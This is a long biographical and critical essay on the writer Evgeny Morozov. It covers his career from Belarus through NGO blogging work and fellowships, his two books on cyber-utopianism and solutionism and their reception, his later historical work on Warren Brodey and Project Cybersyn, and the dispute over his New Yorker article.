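# Evgeny Morozov: Career and Work, from Belarus to Critic of Silicon Valley

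## From Soligorsk to Stanford: education, NGO work and fellowships

Evgeny Morozov, born in Soligorsk, Belarus, in 1984, is a writer and researcher known for criticising Silicon Valley and the political hopes that governments and foundations have placed in the internet. His first book, *The Net Delusion* (2011), attacked what he calls cyber-utopianism, the belief that the internet inherently favours freedom over dictatorship. His second, in 2013, attacked the habit of treating social problems as problems for technology to solve. He has since written on the history of computing, digital capitalism and artificial intelligence. People read him partly for his arguments and partly for his manner, which is rude and often funny. He is unusual among critics of the industry because he was once paid to promote an idea he later attacked, using blogs to spread democracy, in countries like the one he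 grew up in.

### A mining town and a scholarship

Most details of Morozov's early life come from Michael Meyer's long profile in Columbia Journalism Review, written when Morozov was 29 and based mostly on Morozov's own account. Soligorsk is a potassium-mining town where, according to Meyer, half the population works for the state-owned mine. Both of Morozov's parents worked at the mine. In a TED interview, *Fellows Friday with Evgeny Morozov* (2011), he described them as former miners who had risen into middle management. He told Meyer that by the age of six or seven he had realised he would have to earn his way to a life abroad. From age 12 to 17, he studied English every day with a family friend his parents had hired as a tutor, then for several more hours alone, to prepare for the SAT, the American college entrance test.

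Morozov received a full scholarship to the American University in Bulgaria from the Open Society Foundations, the grant-making network of the financier George Soros. An introduction to one of his essays on the website Edge some years later also mentions the scholarship, and Harvard University's *Evgeny Morozov* page confirms his degree from the university. He took a double major in business administration and economics, the usual choice among his classmates from the former Soviet bloc. The teacher who influenced him most was Aernout van Lynden, who had come to the university after 23 years as a war correspondent. When Morozov asked him for help finding money to attend a conference, van Lynden offered to pay for it himself. Morozov then sat in on several of his journalism courses and, at his suggestion, started reading *The New York Review of Books*. He later dedicated *The Net Delusion* to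 van Lynden.

In the summer of 2004 he interned at the bank J.P. Morgan in England, as most of his fellow students wanted to do. He remembers it as "the 10 worst weeks of my life". He finished his degree, gave up the idea of a career in finance and joined a liberal arts programme in Berlin that led to no qualification. He told TED that he had studied philosophy there "for some reason, for a year".

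### Blogs and the colour revolutions

Two pieces of political news caught his attention in this period. In the United States, Howard Dean had lost the 2004 race for the Democratic presidential nomination but had shown how much a candidate could raise and organise online. In Eastern Europe, mass protests, mostly after disputed elections, had brought down governments in Serbia in 2000, Georgia in 2003 and Ukraine in the winter of 2004. Journalists called these the colour revolutions and gave some of the credit to text messages, blogs and even video games, though nobody understood very well how much these had helped. Morozov linked the two, telling Meyer, "Howard Dean lost, but in Eastern Europe you had regimes overthrown." If cheap publishing had helped there, it might help in Belarus, where the same president had held power since 1994.

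Morozov went to work for Transitions (also called Transitions Online), a Prague NGO that encouraged independent journalists to take up new media. It reached 29 countries of the former Soviet bloc, according to the *Evgeny Morozov* page of the Carnegie Council, a New York ethics institute. In a talk at the Council, transcribed as Morozov and Myers (2011), *The Net Delusion*, he said Transitions got most of its money from Western foundations and government agencies. He began there by writing about Belarusian politics. In 2006, when he was 22, Transitions made him its first director of new media.

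Morozov's job was to travel through the Caucasus, Central Asia, Belarus and Moldova and teach journalists and activists to use blogs, wikis and social networks. Transitions Online's *Blogging and New Media* (2007), a notice of a workshop for Belarusian bloggers in Vilnius on 2–4 March 2007, gives an idea of the syllabus: tools for collaboration and managing information, case studies of successful citizen media, and the use of blogs as a watchdog on the traditional press. The job also involved trying to start online communities from nothing around single issues or countries, and to launch sites where users would rank the content, as Morozov described in *Blogging, Podcasting change lives in Belarus and Uzbekistan*, a text he wrote for the 2007 We Media conference. According to The Globalist's *Evgeny Morozov* page, he was also writing a column for the Russian newspaper *Akzia* and keeping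 two blogs.

Meyer found a 2007 video in which an interviewer asks Morozov for the most innovative development of recent years. "Definitely crowdsourcing," he answers, meaning handing a task to a large number of people online, and he recommends the methods of open-source software for much else. At the same conference he gave a presentation called "Putting Community at the Core of Innovation in New Media". About six years later he told Meyer that he had been 23, in a room of editors and journalists in their forties and fifties, "talking some nonsense and they were all buying it". Looking back, it scared him that neither he nor they had noticed.

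### Why he changed his mind

Morozov has told the story of his conversion many times, usually starting with projects that failed. In *Fellows Friday with Evgeny Morozov*, he gave the example of a training session in Prague for Roma journalists. He talked for 25 minutes, with slides on Flickr, YouTube and Wikipedia, before he found out that nobody in the room spoke English and nobody had booked an interpreter. He had promoted Roma blogging himself in 2007, writing for We Media that it would let the world feel the community's suffering firsthand. He took the failed session as typical, though a single case is weak evidence. He said Washington was eager to pay for new media, and plenty of NGOs were happy to take the money for projects that looked good on paper.

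Morozov also criticized the people whom the money attracted. In a lecture at the London School of Economics in January 2011, he faulted young technical talent for caring more about grants and jobs with Western NGOs than about making anything new, according to *Are we ignoring the dark side of the internet* (Lowell, 2011). Much of this criticism is about foreign aid and only incidentally about the internet, and he himself drew the parallel with Western charities in Africa.

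Government behaviour was a more serious problem for the theory, because it showed up in the places where the projects did work. Authorities whom the trainers had expected to be helpless were paying bloggers to spread propaganda. They used social networks to track protesters and gather information on the opposition, and they bought Western technology to censor online conversations and text messages. Some launched cyberattacks on the websites of newspapers and NGOs. Morozov told the Carnegie Council audience that each attack might be over quickly, but a publisher who faced them for a year might give up. The training programmes were based on the assumption that cheap communication helps the weaker side. Morozov concluded, as he told Meyer, that nothing about the tools "magically made them beneficial only to one side".

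When Morozov started at Transitions, he and his colleagues had to persuade wary funders that it made sense to train bloggers in countries where few people were online. A few years later, the State Department and much of the press were promoting the same methods as the best hope for democracy. During the Iranian protests of June 2009, the department asked Twitter to postpone scheduled maintenance to keep the service running. Morozov believed this persuaded Tehran, Moscow and Beijing that Twitter was an arm of American foreign policy, to the detriment of its users there. In January 2010 Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, declared internet freedom a cornerstone of that policy. Morozov also disliked American diplomats' association with technology executives. RFE/RL quoted him asking what was so new about "21st century statecraft", the department's phrase for its digital diplomacy, when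 it meant taking Silicon Valley chief executives to Siberia, Syria and Iraq.

Jeremy Druker, his boss at Transitions, thinks this last development shaped Morozov most. He told Meyer that what Morozov became was a response to "everyone getting on the bandwagon and it becoming a real fad" rather than to the confused and enthusiastic early years. Druker's view deserves some weight because he watched the change from inside the organisation and his account fits the order of events. Morozov left the job before the Iranian protests and Clinton's speech, so they cannot explain why he quit, but they may well explain why a disappointed trainer became a public polemicist.

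Morozov's writing from the time also does not fully match his later account. Meyer dates his frustration with Transitions to the middle of 2008. Yet in *The right to blog*, published on the website openDemocracy on 30 June that year, Morozov (2008) presented blogging as freedom's next frontier and observed that most states had not yet worked out how to make dissidents register their blogs with the police. He had already noticed funders' enthusiasm for blogs, but he was not yet mocking it. He wrote that the people who had once paid for photocopiers in Eastern Europe were moving into blogs, and that one of them had suggested a dedicated fund for cyberactivism.

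A year later he told a TED audience that he had "never really bought into" the argument that enough connectivity brings democracy. But he opened his 2011 London lecture by confessing that he used to be an internet optimist too, and he told TED's interviewer that his columns of 2006 and 2007 were all very optimistic. These accounts are hard to reconcile with what he told the TED audience, and the video and the We Media text support the confession.

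### The fellowships, 2008 to 2012

After Transitions he lived for four years on fellowships. Their dates come mainly from short biographies such as MIT Technology Review's *Evgeny Morozov* and European Forum Alpbach's *Evgeny Morozov*. These two give the same years, but Morozov probably supplied the facts for both, so they count as little more than one source. Stanford University's *Evgeny Morozov* page confirms his post there and names the others, without dates. New America's *Evgeny Morozov* page confirms a fellowship at that Washington think tank but gives a different year.

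| Post | Years in the biographies | Other evidence on dates |
|---|---|---|
| Director of new media, Transitions Online | 2006–2008 | openDemocracy introduced him as an independent consultant on 30 June 2008 |
| Fellow, Open Society, New York | 2008–2009 | August 2008 arrival, in Columbia Journalism Review |
| Board member, Open Society's Information Program | 2008–2012 | 2008 start, in Columbia Journalism Review |
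| Yahoo fellow, Institute for the Study of Diplomacy, Georgetown University | 2009–2010 | 2009 start, in Columbia Journalism Review |
| Visiting scholar, Liberation Technology Program, Stanford University | 2010–2012 | Still there after January 2011, from Stanford University |
| Schwartz fellow, New America Foundation | 2010–2012 | 2012 only, from New America |

New America dates his fellowship to 2012, but that may be only the last year of it, as both short biographies start it in 2010. Morozov has given different lengths for his time at Transitions, two and a half years on the road in one interview and "about three years" in the Carnegie talk. If he was independent by the end of June 2008, the staff job lasted at most two and a half years, and the longer figure may include his earlier writing for Transitions.

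Open Society had paid for Morozov's degree and helped to fund Transitions. In 2008 it gave him a board seat and then brought him to New York.

At the end of that fellowship, in July 2009, he gave the talk that made his name, at the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford. In *How the Net aids dictatorships*, Morozov (2009) mocked "iPod liberalism", the assumption that every Iranian or Chinese who loves his iPod will also love liberal democracy. He argued that people confuse the intended uses of a technology with its actual ones. He said censorship often fails because a banned post spreads to thousands of other blogs, so governments had turned to spin, creating what he called the "Spinternet".

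His best example came from China, where a 24-year-old man died in custody in February 2009 and the police said he had hit his head on a wall while playing hide-and-seek. The case drew 35,000 comments on one website within hours. The authorities left the comments up and invited bloggers to apply as "netizen investigators". Of the 500 who applied, four were chosen to tour the jail and write about it. By Morozov's account, the scandal was forgotten within days. He argued that such consultation can strengthen a dictatorship, because it helps rulers learn what their officials conceal, spreads the blame for failed policies and makes the regime look more legitimate. He added that most people go online for entertainment anyway. TED posted the talk a few weeks before his agent sold the proposal for *The Net Delusion*, and he said it had helped to convince publishers.

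Morozov then moved to Georgetown, where he was the "internet guy" among foreign-policy specialists. He told Meyer that they wanted his opinion on the future of the internet in the Middle East, but not on the future of the Middle East itself. That division of labour assumes that the internet has much the same effect in every country, so someone can be an expert on the effect without knowing the country. Morozov had begun to doubt that assumption. He calls the mistake internet-centrism, the habit of treating "the internet" as one coherent force that explains political and social change. His doubt also applied to his own position, since TED had billed him, a business graduate, as an "internet scientist".

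### The break with Ethan Zuckerman

By then he was falling out with people who had helped him. The best-documented case is Ethan Zuckerman, co-founder of the international bloggers' network Global Voices, who believed the web could connect citizens across borders. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Zuckerman brought Morozov onto the Information Program's board in 2008, which eventually helped him get the New York fellowship. Two years later Morozov began to attack him in public, partly for taking research money from the State Department. The two had not spoken since 2011 when Meyer wrote the article, and Zuckerman declined to be interviewed, so the published account lacks his side.

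Zuckerman's own CV lists $300,000 from the department for research on internet circumvention (ways of getting around censorship), dated 2007. If that date is right, the grant came before Morozov joined the board. By 2010 American policy had changed, and with it the risk of being seen to take American money. Others shared Morozov's worry. The Tunisian blogger Sami Ben Gharbia argued on the website Nawaat that support from Western governments could endanger the activists who accepted it, because many people outside the United States saw Washington's talk of internet freedom as a cover for its strategic aims. A commentator at the Internet Governance Project was similarly uneasy about research institutes that came to depend on US government funds. The objection is about how such money looks in Tehran or Tunis. It does not depend on whether the grant influenced Zuckerman's research, and none of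 this shows that it did.

### Stanford

Joshua Cohen, a Stanford professor who had published some of Morozov's first long essays in *Boston Review*, offered him the place in California. His host programme was called Liberation Technology, a phrase he soon questioned. In the *Journal of Democracy*, Morozov (2011) argued that most talk of "liberation technologies" dealt with technical controls on the internet and neglected political and legal ones, such as a law that treats blogging platforms as mass media and makes them screen every post before it appears.

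*The Net Delusion* came out in January 2011, as the Arab Spring was starting, and made him internationally known at 26. "I had no idea what to do intellectually," he told Meyer of the year that followed. He no longer believed in making pronouncements about the internet, but he lacked the theory to do anything else. He spent 15-hour days reading in Stanford's Green Library and decided that the history of science could supply that theory. He then left for a doctorate at Harvard, in August 2012 according to Meyer in Columbia Journalism Review and in 2013 according to European Forum Alpbach. The earlier date is more likely, since Meyer gives the month and interviewed him in Cambridge while he was preparing for his general examination.

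## The two books, the reviews and the newspaper columns

### *The Net Delusion*

Morozov told RFE/RL that he wrote *The Net Delusion*, published in January 2011, mostly for policymakers. In his view, Washington had started from a false belief, cyber-utopianism, and acted on it with a bad method, internet-centrism. The delusion in the title is the combination of the two. Morozov and Myers call the alternative, a policy free of both, "cyber realism."

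Morozov traced the belief to the Cold War. *Texting Like It's 1989*, the book's second chapter, starts with Hillary Clinton's speech on internet freedom of 21 January 2010, in which she compared blog posts and viral videos to samizdat, the banned writing that Soviet-bloc dissidents copied and passed around by hand. Senators and columnists were meanwhile comparing firewalls, the systems that block websites, to the Berlin Wall. Morozov objected that each metaphor implies a policy. If censorship is a wall, the obvious response is to pay for tools that break through it. But a government can patch a firewall in hours, and a breach does nothing about propaganda, or about Chinese internet companies that police themselves. The samizdat comparison misleads because hardly any samizdat supported the government, whereas Iran, China and Russia have plenty of bloggers who sincerely do.

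The metaphors rested on the idea that information technology had helped bring down communism in 1989. Ronald Reagan had predicted that the microchip would bring down totalitarianism, and a 1990 study from RAND, a Californian think tank, attributed the communist collapse mainly to closed societies having missed the information revolution. Morozov preferred the historians who stress foreign debt, slowing economies and rulers who no longer wanted to fight. He cited Stephen Kotkin of Princeton for the figure that Czechoslovak intelligence counted no more than 500 active dissidents in the country in early 1989. If the regimes were already failing for other reasons, their fall is little evidence of what blogs can do to a stable one.

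This is probably the best part of the book, but Morozov also says that historians disagree too much about the end of the Cold War for anyone to base internet policy on it, and he then, awkwardly, relies on one side of that disagreement. His argument is enough to show that the information story is unproven, which is all he needs against Clinton's analogy. It doesn't show that information made no difference, and he grants that faster photocopiers would have helped the protesters.

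He then turned to how dictatorships use the same tools. His argument about surveillance, in a chapter called "Why the KGB Wants You to Join Facebook", is mostly about cost. A senior KGB officer once described how to bug a flat: one team watched the target's workplace, another watched the spouse's, and about six people went in to drill the wall and repaper it. Because this took so many people, the KGB had to choose its targets. Software can search everyone's messages for "opposition" or "human rights", so the police no longer need to choose a target before they look for an offence.

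Social networks also expose people's contacts, which the secret police once had to extract by force. Morozov tells of Pavel Lyashkovich, a first-year student in Minsk whom two KGB officers questioned in 2009. They knew a surprising amount about his part in the opposition and showed him his page on a Russian social network, where well-known activists listed him as a friend. They asked him to sign a cooperation agreement, and he refused. In Morozov's account, even poor surveillance can be effective, because activists who don't know how much the police can see may censor themselves.

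Morozov's examples of propaganda included the young bloggers whom the Kremlin cultivated to spread conspiracy theories about threats to Russian sovereignty. He illustrated distraction with East Germany, where people who could watch West German television were more content with the regime than those who could not.

### Iran as a test case

After Iran's disputed presidential election of 12 June 2009, hundreds of thousands of people protested, and the blogger Andrew Sullivan announced that "the revolution will be twittered". Morozov replied that Iran had 19,235 registered Twitter accounts on the eve of the protests, or 0.027 per cent of the population. A New York Times column reproduced by Powell's cited this figure from the book. James Harkin, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, added that researchers at Al Jazeera had found only 60 active accounts in Tehran during the demonstrations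 and six after the crackdown. News of most of the rallies spread by word of mouth and text message.

Meanwhile, the authorities used what protesters and their friends had put online. According to a pseudonymous Iranian account that Harkin reviewed alongside Morozov's book, a pro-government website posted photographs of demonstrators and asked readers to name them. Known protesters received texts saying that foreign propaganda had influenced them. At the trials that followed, prosecutors treated one dissident's membership of a Columbia University mailing list as proof of spying. Border officials looked up arriving Iranians on Facebook to find links to dissidents, according to an Economist review quoted in First Things' *Net Delusion*.

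This refutes the idea of a "Twitter revolution", but it is weaker evidence that the internet helped the regime on balance. If hardly any Iranians tweeted, the police also had little to read on Twitter, and it is unclear from this case how many arrests they would have made with informers and wiretaps alone. Phones and websites also helped protesters get around the state media. Morozov showed that both sides could use the tools, but he did not settle which side gained more.

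Morozov's criticism of Haystack, a program meant to hide Iranian dissidents' browsing from the police, was better founded. It concerned the danger of a particular tool and did not depend on a theory of the internet. In March 2010 the State Department gave Haystack a rare export licence, which looked like an official endorsement. Morozov had a security expert examine the program, and the expert called it the worst software he had ever taken apart. Its makers admitted the weaknesses that September, after criticism from Iranian dissidents and others.

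### Published into the Arab Spring

The book reached reviewers as Tunisia's president fell and the protests spread to Egypt. Amy Mollett praised it on a London School of Economics blog in the same week that newspapers credited Tunisia with a "Twitter revolution". The reviewer for Times Higher Education wrote that the timing must be rather inconvenient for Morozov. The reviewer thought Morozov had undermined the claim that the internet promotes democracy, but found his suggestion that it may favour dictators hardly more convincing. Sreberny, a media scholar who had co-written a book on Iranian blogs, called his argument a "one-sided rant". She thought the uprisings showed that internet tools and solidarity on the streets could together produce political change.

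Other writers used the book to interpret the same events. The New York Times column used Morozov's figures on Iran in the debate about Egypt. The paper's review, *Twitter Can't Save You* (2011), called the book brilliant and courageous.

The uprisings count against *The Net Delusion* only if Morozov meant that the internet cannot help protesters, but he had written that Facebook was "something of a godsend to protest movements". Readers had some excuse for missing this. The Internet Governance Project's *What is Evgeny Morozov trying to prove?* (2011) quotes publicity for one of his events, which called the regimes in Tehran and Beijing the web's greatest beneficiaries. The reviewer objects that the book doesn't say this, but blames Morozov for the misreading because he tells long, alarming stories and then adds two or three sentences of balance. The reviewer also points out that Morozov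 shows the internet-centrism he criticizes when he connects gang wars and the trade in endangered species with the internet because gangs and traders use it.

### *To Save Everything, Click Here*

His second book, published in March 2013, moved the argument from dictatorships to democracies and from foreign policy to daily life. It mainly criticizes solutionism, a word he borrowed from architecture and planning. A solutionist recasts a complicated and disputed situation, such as obesity, crime or political hypocrisy, as a tidy problem that the right algorithm can solve. Morozov objects to this recasting because some inefficiency or hypocrisy may be useful, and he argues that someone has to ask whether it is a problem at all before anyone builds a fix.

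The second book broadens internet-centrism to mean the conviction that we live in revolutionary times in which old truths no longer hold. Morozov started putting "the internet" in quotation marks to discourage this belief. The two habits support each other, since people who believe a technology has changed everything are less likely to consult what earlier generations knew about policing or education.

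Morozov's discussion of self-tracking shows how he argues. In his view, nobody's decision to track is purely personal, even when someone buys a pedometer or an app just to lose weight. Healthy people can gain by showing their data to others, such as insurers. Once enough of them do, people who share nothing start to look as if they have something to hide, and those who would rather not measure themselves come under pressure to do so. The legal scholar Scott Peppet, whom Morozov quotes, calls this "unraveling". Morozov concludes that those who refuse to track will be worse off, both socially and in the market for health care. He also warns that a government that can hand citizens a calorie counter may not bother to regulate processed food or stop fast-food chains advertising to children.

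The most careful reply came from Alexis Madrigal (2013), whose review for The Atlantic, *Toward a Complex, Realistic, and Moral Tech Criticism*, called the book the most wide-ranging critique of digital technology he had read. Madrigal broke the insurance argument into five conditions: tracking becomes widespread, people share the data just as widely, the sharing amounts to coercion, those who refuse suffer for it, and the data is worth something to insurers. In 2013 he saw evidence only for the first. He pointed out that blood pressure and weight had been easy to measure for decades, and most people still didn't share them outside the doctor's office.

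He was equally doubtful about the political harm, because food companies had been blaming individuals for obesity long before anyone wore a Fitbit. He thought the argument worked well for smart energy meters, which do let politicians put off larger changes. That seems right, and it suggests that the argument has to be made separately for each technology, as Morozov himself recommends.

### What the method can prove

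Both books are polemics built from cases. Morozov takes a confident statement by an enthusiast, identifies the theory behind it, and describes an episode or an imagined future in which the theory fails. This works well against sweeping claims. The Lyashkovich case alone refutes the idea that social networks are safe for dissidents. But cases chosen because they are vivid can't show how common the harm is or whether it outweighs the good.

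The imagined cases are weaker still. Madrigal complained that Morozov moves without warning from ShotSpotter, a system of microphones police already used to locate gunfire, to an imagined phone app that would turn citizens into sensors. In another passage, Morozov imagines smart buses that sort passengers by race so efficiently that Rosa Parks never gets the chance to refuse to give up her seat. Madrigal objected that Parks was an experienced activist who had looked for a weak spot in the system, and that activists might well find one in a smart bus too. He could not tell which scenarios were forecasts and which were thought experiments.

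Morozov also neglected users, studying what Silicon Valley says about self-tracking but hardly at all what people do with a pedometer. In Reason's *Adam Thierer on Anti-Tech Grump Evgeny Morozov*, Thierer made the related complaint that he thought Morozov treated a few rambling evangelists as typical of the other side. Bookforum's *There is no such thing as “the Internet”* agreed that Morozov debunked the myths, but regretted his attacks on more careful writers such as the Harvard law professors Lawrence Lessig and Jonathan Zittrain.

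Madrigal liked one of Morozov's proposals, an audit board to check companies' secret algorithms for discrimination. Morozov also praised appliances designed to be troublesome, such as an extension cord that twists as if in pain when a device is left on standby, but Madrigal thought almost nobody would use them. In the review *To Save Everything Click Here*, Powell (2013) liked the examples in the last chapter better but found that the critique hardly went beyond saying that not everything is about the internet.

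Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor and one of the book's targets, was harsher. In The Washington Post he called the book a missed opportunity, full of bullying and unfair attacks, and suspected that Morozov wanted to be "a Bill O'Reilly for intellectuals", after the combative television host. Wu had a personal stake, but Morozov's friends also complained about his manner. Joshua Cohen, who had brought him to Stanford, told Columbia Journalism Review that he didn't think Morozov had yet written anything that could withstand the scrutiny Morozov gives to other people's work. Cohen evidently also wrote a note in Boston Review, which describes this kind of criticism as easier than the constructive work Morozov ought to be doing.

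Morozov has answered the complaint about tone more fully than the one about evidence. He said that the field had too many priests and not enough jesters, which Cohen called "bullshit". He also told Columbia Journalism Review that part of his job was to deter nonsense about technology by subjecting the people who produced it to ridicule and bad reviews. He gave some ground on substance, saying that he revises his opinions as he reads and that some of his earlier frameworks were probably incoherent. Soon after the second book appeared, he described it on Twitter as a grenade thrown to test the waters and promised to return in a tank in five years.

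### The column and the long essays

Between the books, Morozov wrote a monthly column that ran in Slate and, in translation, in newspapers including the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, Corriere della Sera in Italy and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil. He later wrote for The Guardian. By 2014, translations of the column were also appearing in Spain and China.

He thought this mattered more than his American reputation. He told Columbia Journalism Review that if Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, paid him any attention, it was because he could publish an op-ed across Europe. The publisher Tim O'Reilly had complained that Morozov wasn't "useful", and in one of his German essays Morozov replied that critics have an intellectual duty to refuse to be. Politico put him on its list of the 28 most influential Europeans for 2018. The list reflects its editors' opinion rather than a measure of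 readership, but it is consistent with his appearing in several national newspapers at once.

Morozov's longest attack was on O'Reilly, in a 16,000-word essay called "The Meme Hustler", published in The Baffler in 2013. O'Reilly had popularised the phrase "Web 2.0", and Morozov held him chiefly responsible for what Morozov called the emptiness of technology debates. O'Reilly had also promoted the term "open source", which described an efficient way of producing code, in place of "free software", which had been a demand for users' rights. Morozov thought the politics disappeared with the change of name, and he saw the same thing happen when O'Reilly took his language into government. The method suits O'Reilly better than it suits pedometers, because the evidence for an argument about someone's words is what he wrote and said.

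In August 2019 Morozov publicly criticized his own literary agent, John Brockman, who represented many well-known scientists and ran Edge, a website and salon where they met technology executives. In "Jeffrey Epstein's Intellectual Enabler", for The New Republic, Morozov argued that Brockman had helped Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender, get access to that circle. He published a 2013 email in which Brockman suggested that Morozov meet Epstein, and said he was ready to leave the agency unless Brockman explained himself. The email is good evidence that Brockman made such introductions, but it can't establish how much Epstein gained from them or how much Brockman knew.

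### "The Taming of Tech Criticism"

By then Morozov had already abandoned the kind of criticism that made him famous. In *The Taming of Tech Criticism*, another Baffler essay, Morozov (2015) reviewed *The Glass Cage* by Nicholas Carr, who warns that automation dulls our skills and wants designers to make tools that ask more of us. Carr worries about what drivers will lose when cars drive themselves. Morozov replied that this compares two kinds of private car and leaves out public transport, along with the political question of who should pay for it. He objected to Carr's praise of work on similar grounds. If challenging activity makes people happy, he argued, they could learn a language or play chess if they had more free time, which unions and parties once fought for.

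He then applied the argument to his own work. He had once written about a smart dustbin that uploads pictures of its contents to Facebook, and had found a whole ideology in it. Now he thought a skilled critic could explain almost anything by assuming that somebody has confused ideas about technology. The dustbin's inventors, he suggested, might simply have found a European Commission subsidy. Critics, he wrote, treat users and manufacturers as "imaginary, theoretical constructs". This is very close to Madrigal's complaint two years earlier, though Morozov doesn't present it as a reply.

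He concluded that "contemporary technology criticism in America is an empty, vain, and inevitably conservative undertaking". Without a political programme that could put sensors and databases to other uses, he argued, the critic can only ask companies to behave better and consumers to choose better, without discussing the market itself. He thought a radical would do better to work on other struggles and write about technology along the way.

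The Frailest Thing's *Tech Criticism! What is it Good For?* (2015) called the essay uncharacteristically confessional. Carr was more critical in *Evgeny Morozov has a litmus test for technology critics*, which acknowledged many important points but accused Morozov of ruling out every approach except his own. Carr has a point, and Haystack supports it. Morozov helped expose a dangerous program without any plan for transforming society, and Iranian dissidents were safer as a result. His pessimism is more convincing on larger questions, such as who owns the data and who pays for the buses, and he soon turned to political economy to pursue them.

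## Historical research, podcasts and The Syllabus

When "The Taming of Tech Criticism" came out in 2015, Morozov was in the middle of a doctorate in the history of science at Harvard. He had entered the programme with one famous book published and another about to appear. According to The Correspondent's *The most important technology critic in the world was tired of knowledge*, he came to find both books too simple and too mainstream, and called his own work "superficial". In them he had accused other people of believing that the internet was without precedent. He needed history to identify the precedents, and in 2013 he began an intellectual history of the internet. His reading soon spread to information theory, the counterculture, LSD, architecture, psychoanalysis and neoliberalism.

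### Warren Brodey and the Boston laboratory

Morozov found his dissertation subject by accident. According to Audible (2024), he came across the work of Warren Brodey, a 1960s psychiatrist, in a Paris bookshop in 2014. He filmed an interview in Oslo with Brodey, then in his nineties, in December 2015.

Brodey was a pioneer of family therapy. He gave up a promising career in Georgetown to work in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, with a connection to MIT. He then became an inventor in the hippie counterculture and finally a Maoist activist, first in Norway and later in China. In *‘A Bath of Continuous Sensations’*, Morozov (2018) traced these changes from 1955 to 1975 and argued that such a career was possible because the boundaries between disciplines in Cold War America were more porous than historians had supposed.

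The dissertation's main finding is that Brodey wanted to use the central ideas of cybernetics, such as feedback loops and control mechanisms, to enrich people's perception through "intelligent environments" and "soft architecture". Historians usually describe these ideas as serving the opposite purpose, making human experience abstract, objective and manageable. As a therapist, Brodey cared about how people experience technology through their bodies and how it changes them, and he distrusted the talk of expertise and objectivity common among academic cyberneticians. His case shows that this other kind of cybernetics existed but not how common it was, and Morozov himself places Brodey on the margins of the movement.

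The research became a podcast, *A Sense of Rebellion*, released in June 2024 with original music by Brian Eno. It centres on the Environmental Ecology Lab, which Brodey and his partners ran on Boston's waterfront in the late 1960s. One founder, Peter Oser, was a great-grandson of John D. Rockefeller, and A Sense of Rebellion's *33 Lewis Wharf* mentions Rockefeller funding and two huge, expensive computers. Another founder, Avery Johnson, was an heir to the Palmolive soap fortune and turned a former quarry into a "cybernetic playground". Morozov blames the lab's failure on the military-industrial complex, resistance from American companies and the founders' own personalities.

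The website for the podcast A Sense of Rebellion makes bolder claims than the dissertation's abstract. The abstract says that architects, designers, ecologists and supporters of "appropriate technology" later took up Brodey's concepts. The website says that we owe smart toothbrushes and smart beds to the lab. Supporting that claim would require evidence that the Boston lab influenced these products, not just a resemblance between the ideas. The website also suggests that AI could have helped people develop new talents and sensibilities, an idea Morozov developed further in his essay "The AI We Deserve".

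The episode notes for A Sense of Rebellion are more careful than its publicity, and they give listeners more to check than most podcasts do. In the notes for *Episode 10*, Morozov cites letters in the Brodey archive at the University of Vienna, marks quotations that he altered slightly for reading aloud, and corrects his statement in the audio that a lecture took place at Harvard.

### How Project Cybersyn was meant to work

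*A Sense of Rebellion* is the second part of a planned trilogy about "tech rebels who failed". The first, *The Santiago Boys* (2023), is about Project Cybersyn, the attempt by Salvador Allende's government in Chile to manage state industry with computers. Morozov first wrote about Cybersyn in a 2014 article that drew complaints from historians.

In *Project Cybersyn*, an extract adapted from her 2011 book *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, the historian Eden Medina describes the problem the project was supposed to solve. By the end of 1971, Allende's government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 of the country's most important industries, and had to run them. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development corporation, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics to company management. Beer arrived in November 1971.

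Chile's national computer centre had four mainframes but could spare time on only one, so Beer designed a network that would connect the factories to that computer by telex. Telex machines send typed messages over telephone lines and other channels. The team found 400 of them in storage, which the previous government had bought but never installed. New ones would have been hard to buy because the United States had cut off much of Chile's credit and foreign currency was running out.

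Engineers would study each factory, choose a few indicators of production and set an acceptable range for each indicator. The factory would send its figures every day. Software using Bayesian forecasting, which revises predictions as new data arrive, would classify each unusual figure as a passing anomaly, a sudden lasting change or the start of a trend. Officials could then focus on the factories in trouble without waiting for long monthly or yearly reports. Beer also planned an economic simulator for testing long-term policies, and an operations room where people could view the information and make decisions.

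Much of this never got beyond a trial. The first results came in March 1972 from temporary software written by the consultants Arthur Andersen in London, while the Chileans still had to study every nationalised enterprise for the permanent version. *Project Cybersyn*, a sceptical reading of Medina's book on the website Bactra, points out that the screens in the operations room had no link to a computer. They displayed slides, and graphic designers drew every chart by hand. The critic found no sign in Medina's account that any decision-maker had consulted the simulator's models.

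In October 1972 truck owners went on strike to bring the economy to a halt, and the government used the telex network to find out which roads were open and to direct fuel and raw materials to where people needed them most. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day, and Medina concludes that it helped the government survive the strike. But Flores decided that no such system could deal with inflation, falling copper prices or a possible coup. Beer, meanwhile, became more ambitious and wanted workers to model their own factories. The project ended when the army overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973.

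### The *New Yorker* article and Eden Medina

Morozov's "The Planning Machine", a review essay on Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, appeared in the *New Yorker* of 13 October 2014. The book had won two prizes, but he named Medina only once, well into the essay, and called her book an "entertaining history".

Nathan Ensmenger, a historian of computing and Medina's colleague at Indiana University, complained to a mailing list of computer historians that the article was "essentially a retelling of Eden's story" and said the magazine had plagiarized her work. In the same thread, Traweek (2014), in *historians & journalists/erasure & credit/Medina & Mills*, called it a "horrible erasure". Thomas Haigh, another historian of computing, wondered how Morozov would react if someone summarized *To Save Everything, Click Here* at length and mentioned it once, in the tenth paragraph, as entertaining.

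In *An Unresolved Issue*, Lee Vinsel (2014) made the fullest case against the article. He complained that readers would take Medina's research and analysis for Morozov's. He thought this was worse because a famous critic in a powerful magazine had done it to a less well-known scholar, and he asked Morozov and the magazine for an apology and a correction. He didn't accuse Morozov of plagiarism, and he knew of nobody who claimed that Morozov had copied Medina's wording.

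Morozov replied on Twitter and Tumblr that the piece was a book review essay and that he had mentioned the book. He said that *New Yorker* reviews name the author more than once mainly when the reviewer is arguing with her. He also said he had done his own research, and posted a photograph of files from Stafford Beer's archive. He insisted that many passages that looked like summaries of Medina did not draw on her book. Vinsel answered that only Morozov could know which passages those were. He also pointed to a review by Louis Menand in the same magazine that named its author early and repeatedly, mostly without arguing.

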